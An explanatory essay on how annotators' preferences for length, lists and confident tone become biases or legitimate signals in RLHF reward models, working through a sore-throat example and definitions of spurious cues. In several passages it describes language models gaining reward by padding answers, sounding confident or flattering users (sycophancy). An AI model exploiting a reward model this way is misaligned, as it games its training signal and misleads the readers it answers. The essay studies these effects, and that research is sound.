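# When a feature that people prefer counts as a shortcut in a reward model

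## How a habit of human judges ends up in a reward model

A reward model is trained on human choices between answers so that it can score any answer. Developers use the scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to compare one language model with another. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* presented an early large use of the method in January 2022: InstructGPT, a family of models that became the new default for the company's developer customers. ChatGPT made the method widely known later that year. RLHF appeals to developers because they don't have to define a good answer. No one can write down a formula for helpfulness, but most people can say which of two answers helps them more.

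*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes in its survey of the evidence that people tend to choose longer answers, though nobody asked them to. Length is a cue, meaning a feature of an answer that a judge or a reward model may respond to. Lists and a confident tone are also cues. Reward models learn to respond to such cues, and researchers usually call the result "bias", as *BiasReducer* (2026) does for length, formatting and confidence. But people may want some of these features. A reader with a practical problem, for example, may want a numbered list. Knowing how a cue comes to affect a reward model's score helps us see which cues should be called biases.

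### What an annotator does

A user asks, "I've had a sore throat for two days. Do I need antibiotics?" One language model writes a short, plain answer: "Probably not. Most sore throats come from viruses, which antibiotics don't treat, and they usually clear up within a week. A few are bacterial, and a doctor can test for that."

Another model writes a long answer of about two hundred words under bold headings. It begins, "You do not need antibiotics. Your sore throat comes from a virus and will be gone within a week." It then gives a numbered list of five things to do at home (rest, fluids, salt-water gargles, lozenges, a painkiller) and a list of warning signs that call for a doctor at once, such as trouble breathing, but it never mentions bacteria.

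Suppose an annotator, a person whose choices or ratings serve as training or test data, reads both answers and picks the longer one.

Commercial developers rarely publish how they organise this work, but the chip company NVIDIA does. Its paper *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, which ran from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better" and had no step for a tie. Each person also wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. For each pair, the team then kept the three verdicts closest together and averaged them, discarding pairs on which even those three disagreed widely.

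Under their guidelines, these annotators were to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Clarity included favouring answers that were more readable because they used paragraphs, lists or tables. Length was normally to have no direct influence, but in a tie annotators were to prefer the shorter answer slightly. So if a reward model trained on these data scores lists higher, it has partly learned a preference that its makers asked annotators to apply.

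### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives it as follows. Give every answer a strength p, a positive number, and assume that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network produces numbers that may also be negative, so replace each strength p by e raised to the power of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by the same term then gives

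P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives 95 per cent. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

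The reward model itself is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training goes through the pairs and computes, for each, the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is small when the model gave the winning answer a clear lead and large when it did not. Say the reward model currently puts the long sore-throat answer one point behind the plain one. It then gave the annotator's actual choice a probability of 27 per cent, and the loss is 1.31; with the long answer one point ahead it would have been 0.31. Training nudges the model's internal weights so as to lower the loss, and it nudges harder the less the model expected the choice. Over tens of thousands of pairs, any feature of the text that helps to predict the winner can gain weight in the score.

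The loss contains the question, the two answers and which of them won, but not the annotator's reason for preferring the winner. Some variants add how strongly the annotator preferred it, but Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that common practice is to reduce even fine-scale ratings to chosen and rejected. The winner is the better of the two answers, but it may still not be a good one.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the annotators' written reasons as well, training a model to write out the justification and then give the verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the same set-up with only the verdict scored 90.0 and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5. Written reasons are also a rough record of what annotators valued. In the 2025 collection, Wang and colleagues found words to do with correctness in 49.4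 per cent of the justifications and words to do with length or detail in 31.2 per cent. An annotator who writes "more thorough" may have valued the extra advice, or the answer's length may have impressed her.

The formula allows for human error, but only if it is random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the assumption behind this family of methods that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they pick the option they value more most of the time and otherwise slip at random. The paper objects that human errors are often systematic, and that people act on reasons that a ranking of options leaves out. If annotators' mistakes lean one way, say towards confident answers, the formula has no separate term for that bias, so the reward model's score includes it as if it were value.

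### From scores to a language model

Once the reward model is ready, the annotators drop out. The language model writes answers to a large stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is the average score minus a penalty,

average r(question, answer) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

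where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's habits of writing have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much that distance costs. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable, at best, on text like the text it learned from.

A small advantage for a cue can grow much larger at this stage. If the reward model adds a fraction of a point for length, the language model can gain that fraction on every question, including those where no annotator would have wanted a long answer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of this effect, compared answers of similar length before and after training. Improvement at equal length made up only 2 per cent of the reward gained on one dataset, and 27 and 53 per cent on two others. The longer answer had been preferred in just 56 to 63 per cent of the pairs used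 to train those reward models.

People are quite willing to choose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* builds a test set of such cases from votes on Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. In each case, the losing answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and has at least as much formatting.

### Four reasons why a cue can go with being chosen

The reward model is supposed to measure some target, here usefulness to the person asking. When the annotator picked the long answer about the sore throat, its length, lists and firm tone could have been related to her choice in four ways.

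She may simply like lists. In that case, she has read both answers and thinks them equally sound, but finds the numbered layout more pleasant, and further checking would not change her mind. This is a taste: she prefers the cue for its own sake and is not mistaken about the answer. For some requests, judges must rely mostly on taste. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question that facts cannot settle.

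Or she doesn't care about length itself but wants full advice, and she has no medical training and little time. Long answers tend to cover more, so she treats length as evidence of coverage. In this pair she is right, because only the long answer contains the home remedies and the warning signs. If someone had padded the plain answer to two hundred words without adding any advice, she would have had no reason to prefer the padded version, but she might have preferred it anyway.

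The firm tone may also have misled her. "You do not need antibiotics" sounds knowledgeable, but nobody can tell from two days of sore throat that the cause is a virus, so the plain answer's "probably" is more accurate. If the tone persuaded her that the long answer was more reliable on this point, she was mistaken, and a doctor's advice might have changed her choice. This is psychologically close to the case of length and coverage, because in both she takes a surface feature as a sign of some other quality of the answer. The cases differ in whether the sign is accurate.

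Finally, the cue may not have affected her choice. Perhaps she chose the long answer because it says when a sore throat is an emergency, and would have chosen it even if it had been a single hesitant paragraph with no list. If the language models that give better advice also write more lists, then answers with lists will win more often across the whole dataset, even though the lists didn't influence anyone's choice.

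A clean example of a cue that travels with good answers comes from mathematics. In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final result in a box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the two formats and left the reasoning alone. Accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to as low as 73. No human fondness for boxes is needed to explain why boxes and correct solutions went together in that test. Since the pattern sits in test data, the experiment cannot tell where the reward models acquired their reliance on the format, only that they had it. (Reliance here means how much a reward model's score changes when the cue changes and the rest of the answer stays the same.)

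Real choices will usually mix these reasons, within one annotator and certainly across thousands. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says a single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the screen she used to compare the responses.

### One correlation, four histories

Suppose four groups of annotators are each moved by only one of the four reasons, and each group picks the long, list-formatted, confident answer in 60 out of 100 pairs like this one. A very simple reward model, whose only input is which answer is longer, fits a group's choices best when it scores the longer answer higher by a gap for which sigmoid(gap) = 0.6. That gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, for all four groups.

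A real reward model takes the whole text as input, so it might learn to reward the warning signs and not the list. But where the two nearly always occur together in the training pairs, the choices provide little evidence about which one to reward. A shortage of data is also only part of why it is hard to infer people's reasons from their choices.

The 0.41 should be judged very differently for each group. For the annotators who like lists, it measures something they want. For those who took length as a sign of coverage, it is useful only while longer answers also cover more, and training may well break that link, because padding an answer is easier than finding more good advice. For the annotators misled by the firm tone, it measures their error. Where the cue merely occurred alongside good advice, it indicates a preference that nobody had. There is a fair case for calling the last two a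 bias, a weaker case for calling the use of length as a sign of coverage one, and hardly any case for the liking for lists, unless one thinks that taste should not count.

Existing definitions don't settle this by themselves. *BiasReducer* describes length bias as a preference for longer or shorter answers "independent of response quality", which is reasonable, but someone or something has to judge quality. The reference standard is the source of those judgments. A shortcut is reliance on a cue beyond what the chosen reference standard supports, so whether the same 0.41 counts as a shortcut can depend on the standard.

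Developers who skip this step can also overcorrect, removing so much reliance on a cue that the model stops rewarding something people have reason to want. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer. An older model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised wordiness so much that a concise wrong answer could score higher than a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues could identify the error in both directions because maths problems have answer keys. There is no answer key for how long, how neatly listed or how confident a good answer to the sore throat question should be.

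## What researchers mean when they call a cue spurious

Researchers who want a reward model to ignore length often call length "spurious". *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the danger as rewarding attributes that "predict labels without tracking response quality", where the labels are the annotators' choices. This description does not specify what counts as quality, and two papers from January 2026 treat length in opposite ways. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length as an example of a factor that does not influence the true reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists length as a quality attribute, alongside factual accuracy and politeness, and lets its weight vary across comparisons.

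The term "spurious" comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. Machine-learning researchers use it more loosely. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because the token's position differed slightly between hospitals and was therefore a clue to how common the disease was at each one.

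Nobody would defend using the token, and there are five different reasons to object to it: it doesn't cause pneumonia, another hospital may place it elsewhere, it has nothing to do with lungs, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a patient could get the wrong treatment. All five reasons apply to the token, but perhaps only some apply to the length of an answer.

### Five objections to a cue

On a common view, two things are causally linked if changing one changes the other, and a correlation without such a link is spurious. A spurious correlation can still be useful for prediction. In Bell and Wang's example, the size of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so one could predict the tides fairly well from the sky. Length is harder to classify, because it may well cause some of the annotators' choices. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025)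 draw a causal arrow directly from length to the annotator's choice. They still call length spurious, because they want the reward model to recover a "true" reward behind the choices, and they regard the arrow as a bias in the labels. A causal definition therefore has to specify which effect is meant, the annotator's choice or the true reward.

More often, researchers mean that the correlation will not hold in new data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, trained a model to predict from the text of Amazon reviews whether readers had found a review helpful. They arranged the training data so that only 30 per cent of the favourable reviews counted as helpful, against 70 per cent of the unfavourable ones, and the model learned to use sentiment. On test data in which 80 per cent of the favourable reviews counted as helpful, it did worse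 than chance. But, as Bell and Wang object, no correlation holds under every conceivable change of data, so a developer has to say which new data matter. For a reward model, these surely include the answers the language model writes during training, where padding may become common even if annotators rarely saw it.

A cue may also be spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, so whether it is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Models often rely on the water in the background, which is spurious if the developer wants them to classify by the bird. If she wants them to classify by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's own features are spurious, even in the same photographs.

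In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues call an attribute causal if it determines quality, as factuality does, and spurious if it only correlates with being preferred. They ask a language model to list the causal attributes and use that list as the reference standard. They also take pairs of answers, attach each pair to a question unrelated to both, and train the reward model to score the two equally, so that remaining differences, such as length, stop raising the score. The method assumes that the relation between causal attributes and reward would be the same with a different annotator. A preference for numbered lists would fail that condition wherever annotators differ on it, so the assumption can rule out a preference before anyone has considered whether to respect it.

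Some researchers instead call a cue spurious because a human would not use it. Image models that recognise animals by the texture of their fur are a standard example, since people go mostly by shape. Bell and Wang doubt that anyone has a complete account of how people see, and some findings about visual perception change substantially when psychologists repeat the experiments in other societies. They add that developers often want a system to do better than people.

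The last objection to a cue is that relying on it causes harm. Abusive posts often mention gay people, because abusers target them, so a filter for toxic language may learn to treat the word "gay" as a warning sign. The correlation is real and stable, but the filter then removes innocent posts that use the word. To apply this test to the confident sore-throat answer, one would check whether it led readers with a bacterial infection to stay at home.

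Bell and Wang counted how often researchers raise each objection. They searched the database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. From a random 200 they kept 49, then added 16 from those papers' bibliographies. They coded these 65 separately, agreed on categories, and applied them to the other 513 papers from the search. That added 222 papers, bringing the total to 287. Failure on new data came up in 126 of them (44 per cent), irrelevance in 104 (36 per cent), harm in 80 (28 per cent) and unlikeness to humans in 53 (18 per cent). Only 12 papers (4 per cent) used a causal definition. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one paper could raise several objections.

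Coding the papers took some judgement, since many never state a definition and the reviewers had to infer one from the stated motive. Still, so few papers were coded as causal that misreading a few would hardly matter. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intends. Their examples support this better than the counts do. One photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, shows an angler holding up a fish and is labelled "tench". The angler is irrelevant only because the permitted labels include the fish but not the angler.

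### Correlation and sensitivity to change

Several researchers have tried to define "spurious" precisely. Matt Gardner and colleagues made a simple proposal that every correlation between a single word and the label should count as spurious. Eisenstein (2022) tests this proposal in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using a toy grammar that generates short restaurant reviews labeled positive or negative.

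With one setting of the grammar, 80 reviews would on average include 30 that praise pizza, 10 that criticise pizza, 10 that praise sushi and 30 that criticise sushi. A review that mentions pizza is then positive three times out of four. The label is therefore correlated with the word "pizza" but not sensitive to it, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes whether a review is positive.

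A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose "was delicious", "was disappointing", "wasn't delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common in a set of reviews. "Wasn't" then occurs in half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, so on its own it gives no information about the label, but adding it to a sentence reverses the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that correlations alone cannot identify spurious features, and that defining them meaningfully requires knowledge of the subject.

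In preference data, longer answers may win often even if nobody chose them for their length. Length may also matter when longer answers win exactly half the time, because people may want long answers about sore throats and short ones about capital cities, and the two preferences may cancel out in the total.

The usual way to express insensitivity to a change is counterfactual invariance, which Veitch and colleagues introduced. Let X be the text and Z the feature that should make no difference. X(z) stands for the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

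f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

If Z is length, the formula requires the reward model to give the plain sore-throat answer and a padded version the same score, so that length has no effect on it. The formula applies only after somebody has chosen Z, and it doesn't help with that choice. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this. They informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave each analyst to decide what that is for the use in question.

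Even once Z has been chosen, making a model invariant to it can make the model's predictions less accurate. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into the part that Z does not affect, the part that Z affects but that does not influence the label, and the part that Z affects and that influences the label. In their example of the last part, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. If Z is enthusiasm, an invariant model has to ignore the extra detail, even where it would improve predictions in every setting. Invariance avoids this loss only if the part that Z affects carries no further information about the label.

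The same problem arises when a developer makes a reward model invariant to length. Suppose that asking for a longer answer about a sore throat adds home remedies and warning signs. If these additions count as effects of length, neither they nor padding may change the score. If the advice is among the things held fixed, only padding must leave the score unchanged. Researchers usually want this narrower requirement, and they approximate it with matched pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single cue.

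Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, say that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50. They therefore sort responses into groups by length and penalise the reward model when its outputs are distributed differently from group to group. Under their assumptions, any model that is invariant to length should have the same distribution of outputs in every group. But if the long answers in a dataset really do contain better advice, a sound reward model should score them higher on average, and the penalty discourages that. Veitch and colleagues admit a similar flaw in their own method, which discards more information than necessary when the cue Z and the part of the text it doesn't affect share a cause.

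### Cues that matter without being enough

A good judge may have to use a cue but should not rely on it alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes such cues from irrelevant ones. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is irrelevant because changing it leaves the review positive. But "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" only because it contains "not". A model has to use "not" to get this example right, but it would be wrong in many other cases if it predicted a contradiction whenever the word appeared.

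Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither. The director's name is low on both, while "not" is often high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency. They concede that on a strict reading this makes nearly every feature of language spurious, because context can almost always alter a word's effect.

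They also tried removing each kind of feature from models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. One cue was a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data, and the other was the share of words the two sentences had in common. An algorithm erased each cue step by step from the models' internal representations. Once word overlap was largely gone, accuracy fell sharply on examples where that cue pointed to the wrong answer. Erasing the exclamation marks made little difference.

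Length in the sore-throat answer is more like the word "not" than like the exclamation marks. Five home remedies and a list of warning signs do not fit into ten words, so a drastic cut would remove some of the useful content, but adding words does not by itself make an answer useful. A method designed for irrelevant cues is therefore likely to cause harm when a developer applies it to length.

### A definition for reward models

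*Reward Bias Substitution* offers an exact definition for reward models, which it needs for a theorem about what benchmarks can certify. It starts with a question x, an answer y, a true reward R(x, y) and a list of measurable features of the answer, such as length, hedging and politeness. A feature is spurious if

average R, given x and all the listed features = average R, given x and all the listed features except this one.

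Length is a spurious cue if, once the question and the answer's other features are fixed, knowing the length doesn't help predict how good the answer is on average. A feature that fails this condition is "structurally relevant".

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on the true reward, the list of features considered, and the set of answers being averaged over. The list is the easiest of these to overlook. If it contains only length, tone and formatting, length will probably count as relevant because it stands in for coverage. If coverage is added to the list, length may become spurious even though the answers are the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* predicts that length will generally be relevant, because it treats comprehensiveness as a direct contribution of length to reward.

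The definition also requires that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is not always possible. A very short answer, for example, has no room for many exclamation marks. More seriously, nobody observes R, and preference data cannot fully identify which features are spurious. In practice, according to the paper, whoever picks a feature for removal declares it spurious by doing so.

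### The same choices under each definition

This invented example shows how far the definitions can disagree. Annotators compare 100 pairs of answers to health questions and prefer the longer answer in 65. In 60 of the pairs, the longer answer also gives more good advice, and annotators prefer it in 45 of those. In the other 40, both answers cover the same points and contain the same number of errors, and annotators prefer the longer one in 20. We assume for now that the annotators' choices reveal the true reward.

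| Length is spurious if it ... | What else one has to know | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| correlates with winning at all | nothing | spurious, since 65 is not 50 |
| has no causal effect on winning | whether the advice changes when the length does | spurious if the advice stays fixed, not spurious if longer answers bring more of it |
| fails on new data | which data | spurious if answers become padded, not spurious for more pairs of the same kind |
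| is irrelevant to the task | what the model is for | not spurious for a quick guess at the winner, spurious for judging the advice itself |
| is something humans would not use | what the annotators went by | spurious if they went by the advice, as the 20 out of 40 suggests |
| is harmful | what happens to the readers | the numbers cannot settle it |
| adds nothing once the other features are fixed | which features are on the list | spurious if coverage and errors are listed, not spurious if length stands alone |

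Whether length causes an answer to win depends on how the answers were written. If a doctor writes them, she decides what to say and the length follows. The advice then causes both the length and the win, so the correlation between length and winning is spurious in the old statistical sense. If a developer tells a language model to write 300 words and the model fills them with advice, the length comes first and raises the chance of winning through the advice. The 100 choices are consistent with both explanations. The even split in the 40 pairs also doesn't rule out a preference for length itself, because the longer answers in those pairs may ramble more. A liking for length and a dislike of rambling could then cancel out, as in Eisenstein's example of "wasn't".

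By the earlier formula, a reward model given only which answer is longer would score the longer one about 0.62 points higher. When the annotators' choices are the reference standard and nothing else differs in the 40 pairs, padding deserves no points and the whole 0.62 is a shortcut. But the target might instead be whether readers still remember the warning signs the next day. Short answers might do better at that, in which case length should lower the score and even a model that ignored length would get something wrong. The 100 choices contain no information about what readers remember.

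Every definition in the table therefore assumes a target, which may be the thing caused, the thing predicted in new data, or the person harmed. Researchers who classify photographs can usually leave the target unstated because they agree on what a cow is. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Their own definition starts with a function that gives every input its correct label, and the sore-throat question has no such function.

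Experiments can hide the difficulty because researchers often plant the cue themselves. Veitch and colleagues replaced "the" with a nonsense word in some reviews, Joshi and colleagues added the exclamation marks, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer four times out of five. Such experiments fairly test whether a method can remove a cue, but not whether it should remove one that nobody planted, such as the length of a doctor's answer.

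### Human-likeness when the model copies humans

Testing whether a model uses the same cues as people works differently for reward models than for image models. An image model is meant to recognise cows, for example, and how people recognise them is separate evidence of whether it has learned the right thing. Because a reward model is meant to predict what people choose, it passes the test if it responds to a cue that swayed the annotators, so the test will count almost none of their biases as spurious.

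The annotator trusted the long sore-throat answer because of its firm tone, and a reward model that gives points for that tone matches her judgment. A model that scores the more accurate "probably" higher departs from her judgment and would fail the test.

The test can catch cues that nobody used, such as lists that merely accompanied good advice, but only if one knows how people decided as well as what they chose. A model that counts words could match the 65 wins out of 100 about as well as one that weighs the advice. Bell and Wang note that researchers who appeal to human-likeness often want the inner workings to match as well as the behaviour. That requires a reliable account of how people decide, and annotators' written reasons provide only a rough one.

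The test also doesn't separate a taste from a mistake, since people both like lists and fall for a confident tone. This problem arises in a footnote to *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which explains that "true" means what the user believes to be true. The paper's method should remove sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, along with other biases. But a user who is wrong may sincerely believe an answer that tells her she is right, and if her belief is the target, rewarding that answer is not an error.

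One could repair the test by asking which cues people would use at their best. The standard might then be a doctor's choices, or the same annotator's choices after she has learned that most sore throats are viral but some are not. Either standard would replace the annotators' actual choices, and the two could give different results. The doctor might reject the long answer for its false certainty, while the better-informed annotator might still choose it for the warning signs.

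## Cues that carry information: length and expressed confidence

An annotator who cannot judge an answer directly has to rely on other cues. The annotator who read the two sore-throat answers may have relied on their length and tone, which was reasonable if long or firm answers do tend to be better. Psychologists have a standard way of working out how much weight such cues deserve.

### Validity and weight

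The lens model describes how people judge something they cannot observe. Egon Brunswik developed it for visual perception, and others later extended it to judgement in general. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster, who predicts tomorrow's weather (the criterion) from cues such as today's temperature and rainfall. A cue's validity is how strongly it relates to the criterion, and its utilisation is how strongly it relates to her forecasts. Her accuracy, or achievement, is the correlation between her forecasts and the weather that follows.

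In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists. Ten of them each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. Data like these also show whether a psychologist overused a feature, giving it more weight than its validity as a cue to IQ justified. A shortcut in a reward model is the same kind of overuse, measured against the reference standard instead of an IQ test.

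Cues tend to correlate with one another, as length does with coverage, which complicates the comparison. A cue's relevant validity is the information it adds to everything else the judge can use.

A judge can also neglect a valid cue or read it backwards. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied the lens model to language models that had to say whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, so the models had encoded the relevant cues. But the models made little use of this information in their answers and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the training data improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, so a cue weight that suits one kind of text can be wrong for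 another.

### Screening off

Suppose that confident answers are right 80 per cent of the time and hedged answers 60 per cent. A judge sees one of each and cannot check either. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, then in 100 such pairs both are right in 48, both are wrong in 8, only the confident answer is right in 32, and only the hedged one is right in 12. The judge should pick the confident answer, because when exactly one of the two is right, it is the confident one 73 per cent of the time (32 out of 44).

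In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a lead of log(32/12), or about 0.98 points, for the confident answer. This lead would be correct for a reward model with no other information. A lead of 2 points would correspond to an 88 per cent chance that the confident answer is the right one, and the extra point would be a shortcut by the standard of correctness.

Now let the judge look both answers up. She finds that the hedged one is right and the confident one wrong, and their tone no longer has any bearing on which is correct. Statisticians say that her check screens off the tone:

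P(right, given the check and the tone) = P(right, given the check).

Most checks are less reliable than that. Suppose she classifies 90 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong answers correctly, whatever their tone. A hedged answer that passes her check is then 93 per cent likely to be right, and a confident answer that fails it is 31 per cent likely to be right. She should follow her check and use tone only when both answers pass or both fail. But if her check is right only 60 per cent of the time, the two figures become 69 and 73 per cent, and she should choose the confident answer even though it failed her check and the hedged one passed. The two answers are equally likely to be right when her check is right about 62 per cent of the time.

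The weight a cue deserves therefore depends on the judge as well as the cue, and annotators and reward models may differ in what they can check. Annotators who knew no chemistry might reasonably have relied on tone, but a reward model built on a strong language model could detect the errors itself, so the annotators' weight on tone would be too large for it. Conversely, chemists who ignored tone might still choose confident answers more often because those answers were more often correct. Tone would then be of some use to a weak reward model trained on their choices.

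Screening off also affects how to interpret a test with matched pairs. Such a test might state the same chemistry claim once firmly and once tentatively. Both versions are right or both are wrong, so anyone who sees them side by side knows that tone cannot indicate which is correct. But a reward model scores each version separately. If it cannot check the claim and has learned from answers like those in the example, it will score the firm version higher, with good reason. The test correctly measures how much the model relies on tone, but whether that reliance is excessive depends on what tone predicts in ordinary answers and what else the model could have used.

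Training can also make a cue uninformative. If half the answers in the example are confident and half hedged, 70 per cent are right overall. A language model that learns only to sound confident every time will still be right 70 per cent of the time, but its tone will no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. Something similar happens to eyewitnesses. Medical Xpress (2017) reports a review by the psychologists Wixted and Wells, who found that a witness's confidence is informative only when she first identifies a suspect. By the time of the trial, repeated identifications, coaching and encouraging feedback may have inflated it. A reward model that favours confidence gives the language model similar encouragement on every question.

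### How much of length is information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate an answer's length from the qualities that come with it. It studies win rates, the share of questions on which a judge prefers one model's answer to a reference answer. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote the reference answers. The paper proposes that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. The paper measures it as conditional entropy, roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the question.

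To test the first part, Hu and colleagues changed desirability while keeping information mass about the same. In one condition they pasted GPT-4's answer three times. This tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below the 50 per cent expected for two equally good answers. Answers with flawed logic, contradictions or offensive language also lost, as did long answers full of broad, unrelated detail. To test the second part, they asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers without changing desirability. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information.

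The pasted answers are good evidence that this judge did not reward length itself. The second experiment is harder to interpret, because a request for detail may change more than the amount of information. Desirability is defined as the probability that the annotator accepts the answer, so the split describes what GPT-4 responds to, not whether GPT-4 is right. More information is also not always useful, as the losing answers with unrelated detail show.

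In the same paper, ten reward models scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten rated the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but by their own account of the win rate, it could equally be a preference for information. They did not test the ten models on the pasted answers, which might have distinguished the two.

They also asked people to vote, first with the ordinary reference answers and then with references of roughly the same length as the answer under test. GPT-4 wrote the second set in five length bands, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate, an existing statistical correction that uses GPT-4's verdicts to estimate what the win rate would have been at equal length. "Quality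 enhancement" was a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together.

| GPT-4's instructions | People's votes, ordinary reference | People's votes, reference of similar length | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 58.9 | 49.4 |

Matching the lengths moved every result towards 50 per cent, but none reached it, so only part of the detailed answers' advantage was tied to length. Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled rate for differing so much from people's votes, by 24 points for concise answers, but they compare it with the first column of votes, where the lengths differ. The correction is meant to estimate what people would prefer at equal length, so the second column is the relevant comparison, and there the gaps are about 6, 2 and 10 points. The correction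 still looks too severe on the quality-enhanced answers, whose additional content people valued even at equal length.

### Questions that call for length

If length is evidence of coverage, its weight should depend on how much there is to cover. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model on this idea. They contrast a request to "explain to me like I'm five", where they expect people to want a full answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where a direct one will do. Their model has three outputs on top of a shared language model. One scores quality, and training pushes its correlation with length towards zero. Another scores length. The third reads only the question and sets a weight w, so that

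score = quality score + w(question) × length score.

The study compared its model with an ordinary reward model and two that suppress length regardless of the question. The first was trained on data balanced so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The second, ODIN, also splits the score into quality and length but discards the length part. All four models were trained on WebGPT, a collection of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions.

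| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Error rate where the longer answer won | Error rate where the shorter answer won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

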